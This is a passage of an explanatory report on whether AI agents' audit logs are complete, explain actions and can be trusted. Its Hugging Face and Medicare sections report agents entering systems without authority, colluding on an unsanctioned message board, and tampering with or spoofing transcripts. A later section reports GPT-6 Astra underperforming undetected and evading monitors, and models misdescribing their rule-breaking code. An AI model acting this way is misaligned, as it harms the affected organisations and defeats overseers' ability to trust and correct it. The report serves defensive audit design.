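The two results for Linux Audit look contradictory, but different settings may explain this. Sekar and colleagues lost no events with it, apparently because it held the test program back until it could keep up. The earlier study lost nearly all events with the buffer at its maximum of 77,000 messages. Once a buffer is full, the system must either make the program wait or lose the event. A control point faces the same choice when it can't write to its log. A bigger buffer only postpones the choice, and raising the buffer from 8 to 768 megabytes slowed event generation by 35%.

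eAudit is the researchers' own tool, and its result shows that the losses aren't inevitable. It uses eBPF, as Tetragon and Tracee do, so eBPF alone doesn't explain their losses. Before Sekar and colleagues tuned eAudit's buffers, it too lost more than half the events on many multi-core workloads.

Losses also distort speed measurements. CamFlow appears fairly light at full load partly because it drops most of the work. A slowdown figure for any monitor, including AgentSight, is therefore more informative with a loss figure beside it.

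Most agents put less strain on a computer than these tests do. A coding agent is more likely to compile a program than to make system calls in a tight loop. When Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, sysdig missed very few events, but Tetragon and Tracee still lost a significant share. An agent can also create a heavy load by accident, for example by starting a large parallel test suite. Sekar and colleagues warn that an attacker might create a harmless-looking load on purpose so that the tool drops the events that matter.

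The record may be least complete for the periods when an agent was most active, because collection tools can lose events that arrive in bursts. *Kellect* (2022) describes a load test of Sealighter, a tool that collects events on Windows. The test program started many threads at once, and Sealighter couldn't process the events in time. It began losing data in the second cycle of the test and was losing file-system events by the third.

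A lost event can also make the surviving entries less informative. When a program opens a file on Linux, the kernel assigns the open file a number, and the program's later reads refer only to that number. If the entry for the opening is lost, a thousand intact entries for reads no longer show which file the program read, so a record missing very few events can still lose much of its information. Sekar and colleagues therefore had to log the calls that assign these numbers.

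Some tools at least warn the operator that operations are missing from the record. In *go-audit*, an alternative program for collecting Linux Audit's events, a "no buffer space available" error means the program isn't receiving events as fast as the system generates them, according to its documentation. The error doesn't show which operations are missing.

### Missing file reads in Microsoft 365 Copilot

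A log can also lose operations on an idle machine. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can summarise a company's documents. When it does, the audit log should show that it accessed the file on the user's behalf. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries were missing.

According to Korman's account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the audit log did not record Copilot's access to a file if the user asked for a summary without a link to it. This worked on any file and could happen by accident, as it did when Korman was trying to produce ordinary log entries to test a product. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

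Korman describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry. A missing entry would lower coverage, but an entry without the file's name could leave coverage intact and lower fidelity. In either case, a search of the log for a stolen document's name would find nothing.

Korman's account doesn't give the technical cause. The symptom suggests that the log entry depended on whether Copilot's reply linked to the file, when it should have depended on whether Copilot read the file. Nothing in the account suggests that Copilot ignored file permissions, so access control may have worked correctly. A designer can avoid this kind of gap by having the software write the entry when it opens the file, before the model generates its answer.

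Microsoft classed the problem as "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Three days earlier, the company had told Korman that it didn't plan to inform customers. A customer who still holds logs from before the fix can't tell from them whether any reads are missing, or which ones.

Gaps that a vendor documents are easier to handle, because the operator can add another source. For example, an auditor who knows that Docker's first audit logs left out its MCP gateway won't take the lack of recorded refusals as evidence that the gateway refused nothing. Sekar and colleagues point out a similar limit in Sysmon for Linux, which records a small set of events, such as process starts and network connections, so it can't show how data moved between files.

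Nian and colleagues propose publishing such limits for every agent product on an "Auditability Card" with six questions. The first is which relevant actions the system records, and the last is what happens when logs are missing. They note on their sample card for Aegis that the system doesn't cover chains of delegation and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. The card would be more useful if it also included a direct question about exclusions, because a vendor can accurately list what it records and leave the reader to work out what it doesn't.

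### The Hugging Face and Services Australia incidents

In two incidents in 2026, agents OpenAI was running internally entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI held the records of the agents' runs, and each affected organisation held whatever its own systems had logged.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's forensic team later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs. The team could therefore describe the attack in detail, but it needed evidence from elsewhere to identify whose agents had carried it out.

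Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct how the connection was made. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Each company had identified the same credentials from its own evidence, and the connection became clear when they spoke.

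METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, so a log of any single agent's operations would have shown little of what the group did.

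An investigation's time window, like its list of relevant actions, determines which operations are counted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the web version on Redwood Research's site lists 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the earliest weeks, since OpenAI's own report traces the behaviour to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

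The surviving records also needed checking. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

Part of the failure was in enforcement and part was in reading the evidence. OpenAI's August technical report concludes that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that self-assessment is right, OpenAI had a suitable check but ran these agents without it, which is a clear case of a path without a control point. The same report acknowledges that OpenAI missed warning signs weeks earlier and failed to act on them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. A more complete log wouldn't have helped with signs that nobody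 followed up.

#### Services Australia

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to its portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, mostly from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
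|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in some accounts) | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

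OpenAI found the activity in a review that began after the Hugging Face incident and covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review could find it because OpenAI had stored the runs, but nothing flagged this one in June, and no one looked at it until long afterward.

Services Australia evidently hadn't noticed the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The published accounts don't make clear whether the portal's log lacked the relevant entries or contained them but nobody had read them. More logging is called for only if the entries were missing.

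In its email, OpenAI said its records showed that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It also reported finding no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The absence of patient data from the run's record is strong evidence if the record contains every command and every reply from the server, but much weaker if some are missing. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence, which the agency could compare with its own.

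Accounts of the agent's other activity show how easily an inquiry can miss a failed attempt if it covers only what the agent obtained. In September the government was checking three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that these interactions appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Both accounts are consistent with the agent having obtained only public information there.

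A third case ended much sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and its staff contained the incident within an hour. The institute ran both the agent and the monitor, so it didn't have to wait for another organisation's records. One success under test conditions doesn't show how often such monitoring works.

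### Reconciling two logs

An operator can look for missing entries by comparing the control point's log with the log of the system that received the operations, which is called reconciliation. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident. It says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's (OpenAI, 2026).

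Suppose an operator wants to check one week of uploads to the report service from the earlier example. The operator exports the gateway's entries for upload requests and the service's entries for the agent's account. The two logs should cover the same period, with a few minutes' margin because their clocks may differ. The operator matches the entries by report number or, if that is missing, by the account, the file's name and size, and the time.

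Suppose the gateway allowed 190 uploads and refused 10, while the service recorded 197:

| Gateway's log | Service's log | Number | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Stored | 188 | The upload went as recorded |
| Allowed | No entry | 2 | The upload failed or is still in transit, or the service lost its entry |
| Refused | No entry | 10 | The refusal worked |
| Refused | Stored | 0 | The refusal had no effect, or the agent found another route |
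| No entry | Stored | 9 | The upload bypassed the gateway, the gateway lost its entry, or somebody else used the account |

The exercise was needed to find the nine unmatched uploads, because the gateway's log could not have revealed them. The operator can now investigate each one. The gateway's coverage of completed uploads to this service was 188 out of 197, or 95%, if all nine came from the agent, and 100% if a colleague made them by hand with the same account. Giving each agent a separate account would remove the doubt about who made them.

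The ten refusals matter too, because a stored report that matches a refused request is evidence that enforcement failed. Neither log would show this alone. The matching has to allow for a changed file name or a second attempt through another tool.

Reconciliation can find only operations that appear in at least one of the two logs. If the agent read a local file and sent nothing, the gateway and the report service may both have no entry. Both logs may also lack a read that the service doesn't record, or an event that both systems dropped during the same burst of activity. The two logs can therefore match perfectly no matter how many operations are missing from both.

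Finding missing operations also depends on knowing which systems' records to check. The operator in the example would compare the gateway's log with the report service's log, because uploads are supposed to go there. Nobody would think to request records from stats.example. A network proxy's log can list the destinations, provided all traffic passes through it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to search its own runs before it could know that Services Australia might hold matching evidence.

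The other organisation may have no useful log, may have deleted it after a few weeks, or may refuse to share it. A log that keeps entries for 30 days would have deleted those for the relevant day almost two months before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. A service's log may also contain other customers' data, which the service can't simply hand over. One open research problem that Nian and colleagues list is how several parties, each with a partial record, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

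## Can the record show why the agent acted and who was responsible?

A log can contain every operation and still leave an auditor unsure why the agent performed one of them. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to "summarize our Q4 sales performance". The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, reads a table of employees' pay, and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read Slack channel. Suppose a gateway allowed all four operations, and the next morning someone asks why the agent read the pay table. The question can mean three things:

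- Which rule allowed the read?
- What had the model read before it asked for the table?
- What led the model to ask for it?

The decision record shows which rule allowed an action. When a reporting agent reads a file in the finance folder, the entry might be "allowed, rule fin-2, policy v12", where fin-2 lets reporting agents read anything in that folder. This explains why the agent could read the file, but the same rule covers hundreds of others, so it doesn't explain why the agent requested that one.

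### What the model had read

Suppose the sales spreadsheet contained a note, "check commissions against the pay table". The note reached the model inside the file's contents, so a gateway that handles the tool's reply could have stored it. But some logs, such as Zscaler's, keep only a short summary of what a tool returned. The agent's program has to supply the rest of the model's input, such as the operator's standing instructions and anything the agent saved from earlier sessions. Even if the record includes a hash, like the one in the sample entry of *Clawed and Dangerous*, somebody still has to keep the input itself.

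Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose organising audit records into "causal decision paths", which link the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations behind an action. For the pay table, the path might be:

```
user's request     "Summarize our Q4 sales performance"
tool result        sales_data.xlsx, including the note on commissions
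model call 3       full input stored
tool call          read pay-table.xlsx
policy decision    ALLOWED  rule fin-2, policy v12
tool call          post breakdown to Slack
```

An auditor can read this from top to bottom instead of joining several logs. But calling the path "causal" overstates what it shows. The note was in the model's input, but the model may have ignored it and asked for the table because of something else in the same input. Nian and colleagues write in *Auditable Agents* that a trace records what each step did, "but not what it relied on".

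With the full input, an investigator can at least test the note's influence. They can run the same model on that input 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, and count how often it asks for the pay table. If it asks 80 times with the note and 3 times without, the note probably mattered. A single replay would prove little, because agents vary from run to run. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three example applications 25 times each and got 22, 25 and 25 different sequences of events. The test also requires the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn.

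### What the model writes about its reasons

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or call a tool. If the agent's program stores this reasoning, the log might contain the sentence "I need the pay table to work out commissions". Such a sentence is weak evidence of what led the model to request the table, though it looks like an explanation.

Researchers usually test such reasoning by adding a hint to a question, then checking whether the model's answer follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

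*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the answers users receive. Twelve models with openly available weights answered 498 questions, each paired with a misleading hint. In 10,506 cases the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and in 55.4% of these the reasoning and the visible answer diverged. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Some of the 10,506 may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. Still, an operator who stores only the agent's visible messages can't assume they match its reasoning.

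Newer models may make the chain of thought less useful to auditors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but still calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

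Stored reasoning is still useful because it can show an investigator what to test first, as when the agent wrote "the note tells me to check the pay table". An innocent explanation deserves less weight, and so does silence about a possible cause, because *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a check that suits this case. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and sees whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the agent said it needed the pay table because the task involved commissions, but still requests it when the task doesn't, its stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

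### Who asked for the operation

The person who starts a task may be several steps away from the operation. Suppose the user, m.ortiz, gives the sales summary to a planning agent, planner-1. It passes the research to a second agent, research-4, which reads the pay table through a file tool. The file server's log could identify the caller in several ways, all of them accurate:

| Caller in the log | What a reader would conclude | What the entry leaves out |
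|---|---|---|
| reporting-svc, a shared account | Some program with this account's password read the table | The user and both agents |
| m.ortiz | m.ortiz opened the table | Both agents |
| research-4 | This agent read the table | The user and planner-1 |
| research-4, for m.ortiz | The agent read it on the user's behalf | planner-1, which may have changed the task |
| m.ortiz, then planner-1, then research-4 | The task passed along this chain | What each one asked the next to do |

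Logs often name only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that an agent's call often looks the same in the log as the user's own action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

The last caller is the easiest to record. But if planner-1 had told research-4 to "include pay by region", which m.ortiz never requested, a log that named only research-4 would point to the wrong agent. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, therefore has separate fields for the agent that selected an action and the agent that issued the call. It also has fields for the chain of callers, their combined authority, the tool and the rules evaluated. A summary such as "the agent decided" doesn't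 show whether the agent was following instructions or acting on its own.

People other than the user may share responsibility. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a record that includes the policy's owner, the holder of final authority, and whether the agent used a company or personal account. If fin-2 was too broad, the policy's owner is a better person to question than m.ortiz. The record should also identify who or what approved each request. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's runs of a supply-chain application, an average of 9.3 requests per run went to review, and a script approved them so that the runs could finish unattended. Their logs identified the script as the approver. If a log contained only "approved", a reader would probably assume that a person had reviewed the request.

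### What signed delegation records add

Login systems can already record some of the chain. In a procedure called token exchange, an agent trades the user's token, a signed digital pass, for a new one that names both the user and the agent. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), each further agent adds another nested name, so the gateway receives the whole chain. But Prakash (2026) says in *AIP* that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) supports the first account, at least as a description of what the standard allows. An operator would have to check whether its login server fills in the names.

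*Bounded Agents* adds that recording a chain doesn't limit what passes along it. If planner-1 hands over all of m.ortiz's permissions when research-4 needs only one, the log can faithfully record an excessive delegation. Prakash's proposal covers both the record and the limits. Each agent adds a signed block to the token, and no block may grant more than the one before it. Adapted to the sales summary, Prakash's worked example looks like this:

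```
BLOCK 0   signed by m.ortiz's system
    may use read_finance, post_slack    budget $5.00
    at most 3 delegations    expires in 30 minutes

BLOCK 1   signed by planner-1, for research-4
    may use read_finance    budget $1.00
    purpose: "fourth-quarter sales by region"

BLOCK 2   signed by research-4
    completed    hash of result    cost $0.03
    status: self-reported
```

Before the file server returns the table, it checks the signatures, the expiry time and the limits in blocks 0 and 1. When research-4 finishes, it adds block 2. The token then shows who started the task, who passed it to whom and under what limits. In ten test runs with a real model, creating and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, a delay too small to justify leaving them out.

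The signatures are limited evidence of why the agent acted and who was responsible. Block 0 shows that m.ortiz's system issued the authority, but m.ortiz may never have looked at its terms. Block 2 is research-4's own account of its work unless planner-1 or an outside party checks the result and adds a signature. The purpose stated in block 1 is planner-1's own account. The server must reject a token with an empty purpose, and did in all 100 of Prakash's attempts, but it would accept the word "research". If read_finance covers the pay table, the token permits the read whatever its purpose.

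Some designs check less than this. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents that verify their direct caller's signature, and notes that this doesn't establish the authority of the whole chain. Another of its safeguards relied on a secret key that several agents shared. Any agent with the key can produce valid evidence, so the evidence, like a record from a shared account, doesn't show which agent produced it.

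A log can help readers by marking which of the names in it have been checked. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that holds an agent's credentials and writes an entry whenever it signs or refuses a request. The entry names the agent and the person whose mandate it acted under. For local actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, the component can rely only on what the agent's program reports, and it labels those entries to show this.

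It is harder to establish who was responsible when several companies are involved. *AI Identity* (2026) states that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised an action at the third or fourth step of a chain. No standard makes the companies' logs compatible either.

### Which task an operation belonged to

Even a full chain of names may not identify the task, because m.ortiz could have given the same agents two jobs that afternoon, such as a sales summary and an update to a report. Mishra and Sharad illustrate the difficulty with five events, in which an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report. An auditor would find one task by grouping the events by time, two by grouping them by tool, and five by grouping them by trace identifier. The log would be the same in all three cases, so the auditor couldn't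 tell from it which grouping is right.

Their general proof uses the same reasoning as the earlier example of the missing file label: if nothing in the log depends on the task, at least two assignments of operations to tasks fit it. (An earlier example in the paper doesn't work as printed, because its two groupings select the same events, but the proof doesn't depend on it.)

Mishra and Sharad propose that the gateway issue an identifier when the user hands over a task and attach it to every call made for that task. If an agent delegates further, the new identifier refers back to the old one. A call that arrives without an identifier gets the label "unknown". In their simulations of three workflows without these identifiers, the events of a single task typically fell into 35 unconnected groups in one workflow and 55 in another, and stayed together only in the third. The identifiers connect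 these groups by design, but only for calls that go through the gateway.

### When only the text survives

Sometimes the log is gone and the auditor has only a report that several agents wrote together. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, a method that marks the text in advance so that an auditor can still recover which agent wrote each part.

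A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score before it picks one. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, so over a long passage the favoured tokens turn up more often than they would by chance. An auditor who has all the keys slides a window along the text and checks how well each stretch matches every key. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the best match changes, then credits each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

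| Test | With the marks | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens credited to the right agent, with 4 to 6 agents | 0.818 to 0.867 | 0.729 to 0.766 for a method that matches text to a profile of each agent; 0.744 to 0.842 for two existing watermarks |
| Naming the agent that caused a failure, with agents' names in the transcript | 33.13% to 54.16% | 35.20% to 54.33% without marks |
| The same, after removing the names | 21.51% to 24.45% | 0% to 4.17% without marks |

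The first row concerns who wrote the text. The marks help, but a method without them already gets about three-quarters of the tokens right. The other two rows concern who caused a failure, which is much harder to determine. Even with every name in the transcript, the best method was right only about half the time. Without the names, the marked version was right less than a quarter of the time, and the unmarked version scored close to zero because the transcript no longer named any agent that could be blamed. The comparison doesn't include random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four agents.

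The method can't recover operations. In the sales example, it might show that research-4 wrote the Slack post, but not who read the pay table. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a watermark for agents' behaviour, says that the marked tokens are largely lost when a program turns the model's decision into a tool call. Also, for many decisions only one tool makes sense, so a mark that pushed the agent towards another would damage its work.

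The auditor also can't recover which agent instructed which. The method gives the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. An agent that gave instructions but wrote none of the final text leaves no mark. The method also requires the agents' operators to have installed the marking beforehand and given the auditor the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the researchers didn't test the method against attempts to remove or forge them.

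### Does responsibility depend on the reason?

Nian and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* that an audit should cover the actions that matter to a policy, not every internal state of the model. On this view, an auditor needs to find out whether research-4 had permission to read the pay table and who gave it the task, neither of which depends on the model's reasons.

Responsibility can also follow from a contract. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. An agent can't pay damages, so its operator would presumably have to. The parties would then know in advance who pays if something goes wrong, without having to interpret a chain of thought. A record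 of actions can even draw attention to the pay table if, as Mishra and Sharad suggest, a task is flagged when it first reaches a new kind of data without a new approval.

The opposing view is that who is at fault for a read depends on what caused it. If an outsider planted the note in the spreadsheet, the company needs to find out who planted it and who let an untrusted file into the task. If planner-1 added pay to the research, its developer should explain why. If m.ortiz asked for pay figures in a later message, m.ortiz should explain the request. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their records can't separate these cases, since an action that an attacker induced counts towards the user's task like any other. A company that relied on those records alone could discipline m.ortiz for something an attacker caused.

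The second view is right that a list of actions isn't enough to assign blame, but a log could still record most of what is needed. The messages between m.ortiz, planner-1 and research-4 and the contents of the spreadsheet would distinguish all of these cases without access to the model's motives. The case is harder if nothing in the input explains the request. The company could still decide whether the read broke a rule and who is liable for the harm, but neither the decision record nor the model's own explanation would establish whether the agent would do the same thing in its next task.

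## Can the record be trusted when the control point or the agent writes it?

An auditor who relies on a log has to know who could have written to it. For many agents, that includes the agent itself.

### Agents that keep their own logs

A coding agent's program saves its transcript on the user's machine so that the user can close a session and resume it later. This file is often the fullest record of what the agent did. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents could change their transcripts. In the least restricted permission mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI both rewrote theirs. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter on one kind of shell syntax happened to catch it, and nothing protected the file itself.

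The researchers also added a forged entry to a saved session and then resumed it. Each of the three programs passed the entry to the model as a user message in all eight of its runs. The programs ignored entries in the wrong format, so they evidently check format but not origin. An agent could therefore act on an instruction that no user gave, and an auditor who read the transcript would blame the user.

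Li and colleagues don't class this as an exploit, because an attacker would need write access to the user's files. This requirement limits what an outsider can do, but a coding agent often has write access as part of its normal work.

General-purpose assistants have a similar weakness. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues reported in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026) that most OpenClaw-type agents write their logs to a simple JSON text file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. The researchers attacked four such agents in their recommended default settings. They reset the machine before each attack and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

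Log tampering worked on OpenClaw, NemoClaw (which runs OpenClaw inside a container) and IronClaw (a reimplementation whose developers made security a main goal), but failed on Nanobot, the smallest of the four agents. The attacker only needed to be able to send messages to the agent. Stricter settings might have prevented some of the tampering, but Pirch and colleagues argue that ordinary users can't be expected to know which settings to choose.

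Operating systems have long handled this better. An administrator can mark a Linux log file as append-only, so programs can add entries but can't edit old ones. The administrator can also restrict who may write to the log folder.

Agents sometimes interfere with their records. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. The spoofed material mentioned earlier consisted of false tool calls in the transcripts.

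The same paper tested models on programming tasks in which they couldn't touch the logs. Some models still broke the rules to pass the tests, and hid this in their reports and code instead. The models described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of the reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of the solutions. Protecting the log is still worthwhile because an auditor can check such reports against it.

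### How a hash chain works

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to link its entries with a hash function. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, its hash, and a small change to the text produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

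A toy hash chain is easy to check by hand. Suppose an agent exports customer records three times, and each log entry is the number of records exported. Each new hash is the last two digits of (7 × the previous hash) + the new entry, and the chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Records exported | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 85 | 7 × 40 + 85 = 365 | 65 |
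| 3 | 12 | 7 × 65 + 12 = 467 | 67 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 from 85 to 8 to make the export look smaller. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 40 + 8 = 288, so the hash should be 88, but the log contains 65. If the forger also changes 65 to 88, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 7 × 88 + 12 = 628, so the hash should be 28, but the log contains 67.

If the forger also changes 67 to 28, every entry matches and the log passes the check. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can overwrite the whole file can redo all the hashes. Only an auditor who had kept the number 67 somewhere else would notice that the last hash was now 28.

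The toy function has a second weakness, which is that an edit can leave the hash unchanged. Changing 85 to 185 gives 465, and the hash is still 65. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. That removes only the second weakness. If the agent can overwrite the file that holds the chain, the chain reveals little beyond accidents and careless edits.

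### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection from 0 to 3. The last column below adds who could still change the log without detection.

| Level | How it works | Who could still change the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing protects the entries | Anyone with write access |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them | Whoever administers the storage |
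| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it | Whoever can rewrite the rest of the chain, unless someone else holds a later hash |
| 3: signed | A digital signature covers each entry or batch | Whoever holds the signing key |

The signer keeps a private key and uses it to create a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A third party can therefore verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Aegis, the firewall described earlier, chains and signs its entries, which puts it at level 3. In their survey, Nian and colleagues found only two approaches that offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

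The ranking can mislead because it describes the form of the log but not who can access it. A hash-chained file in the agent's own folder is at level 2, and an append-only store on another machine is at level 1. If the agent is the suspect, the append-only store is much better evidence. Similarly, a signed log is no better than an unsigned one if the private key is in a file that the agent can read.

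### What chains and signatures don't detect

A hash chain links only the entries that were written. Suppose a gateway handles requests r-301, r-302 and r-303 but never writes an entry for r-302. The entry for r-303 then follows the one for r-301, and every hash and signature is still correct.

A jump in the sequence numbers reveals the missing entry only if the gateway assigns each number when the request arrives, before it writes anything. The gateway can also keep a separate count for each service and send the number with each request it forwards. The service's record might then contain a number that is missing from the gateway's log. But an attacker who controls the gateway can assign any numbers they like, and a request that bypasses the gateway never gets one. In either case, finding the missing operations requires comparing the gateway's log with another log.

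Neither hashes nor signatures can detect an entry that was false when the gateway wrote it, because they cover whatever text the writer supplied. If the Hugging Face agents had worked under a system that chained and signed their transcripts as written, the spoofed tool calls would now have valid signatures. Honest mistakes can also be signed. For example, a program might sign the default outcome "success" in Microsoft's draft before the result is available.

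For operations on another system, the remedy is a receipt signed by the service that received the request. For the upload in the "npm test" example, it might contain:

```
RECEIPT   signed by reports.example
    request r-302   account ci-uploads   10:02:56
    stored as report 7741   84 KB
    hash of the file received
```

The gateway stores this receipt with its outcome record. An attacker would need both the report service's private key and the gateway's to fake a successful upload. If the gateway discards the receipt, the service may still have a copy. In Errico's AARM specification, by contrast, the control point issues the receipts itself, so they don't add a second source.

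An operation that involves several companies produces several receipts that have to be linked. Fortune (2026) describes doing this with a task reference that travels with each request and appears in every participating company's record. The reference identifies one job without containing a name or account number, and it gives the agent no authority by itself.

Receipts have limits too. A refused request never reaches the service, so nobody can issue a receipt for it. A local operation, such as deleting a file, has no outside recipient to issue one. A service can also sign a false receipt, although a separate organisation would then have to deceive the agent's operator.

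An attacker can also delete the newest log entries, which describe the attack. Deleting the last 50, for example, leaves a valid chain with valid signatures. An outside witness makes the deletion detectable if the gateway regularly sends it the latest entry number and hash, perhaps every hour. These reveal almost nothing about the contents. If the witness received number 412 at 11:00 and the operator later produces a log that stops at 380, at least 32 entries are missing. The gateway can also write a short entry every minute, even when no requests arrive, so that an unexplained gap stands out.

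The witness doesn't protect entries made after the gateway's last report. If the gateway reports at 11:00 and an attacker takes it over at 11:40, the attacker can remove the 40 minutes of entries in between. More frequent reports shorten that gap.

Someone who holds the signing key can write a whole new history, with new hashes and genuine signatures. A witness also detects this, because the new log won't produce the hash that the witness received at 11:00. The witness has to be independent of the operator, who could otherwise change both records. An operator could also show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer, and the two would discover this only by comparing hashes.

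Storing the keys separately limits the damage if one is stolen. Suppose a separate log server holds the signing key and signs each entry number only once. An attacker who takes over the gateway can then send false entries to the log server but can't replace earlier ones. Entries written before the takeover remain good evidence, so the auditor has to work out when it happened. If the gateway holds the key, the auditor has to doubt every entry that a witness can't confirm.

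### One fault, two errors

When one component both enforces the policy and writes the log, a single fault can cause a wrong decision and also hide it. Suppose a gateway remembers users' logins to save time and, because of a bug, treats a request from k.adeyemi as one from m.ortiz. Only m.ortiz may read the payroll. The gateway allows the read and writes:

```
read payroll.xlsx   for user m.ortiz   ALLOWED   rule pay-1, policy v12
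```

An auditor who applies rule pay-1 to this entry will get "allowed" again. The hash and the signature are correct, and m.ortiz appears to have read the file. The auditor could find the error only from a source that didn't rely on the gateway to identify the requester, such as the login server's record.

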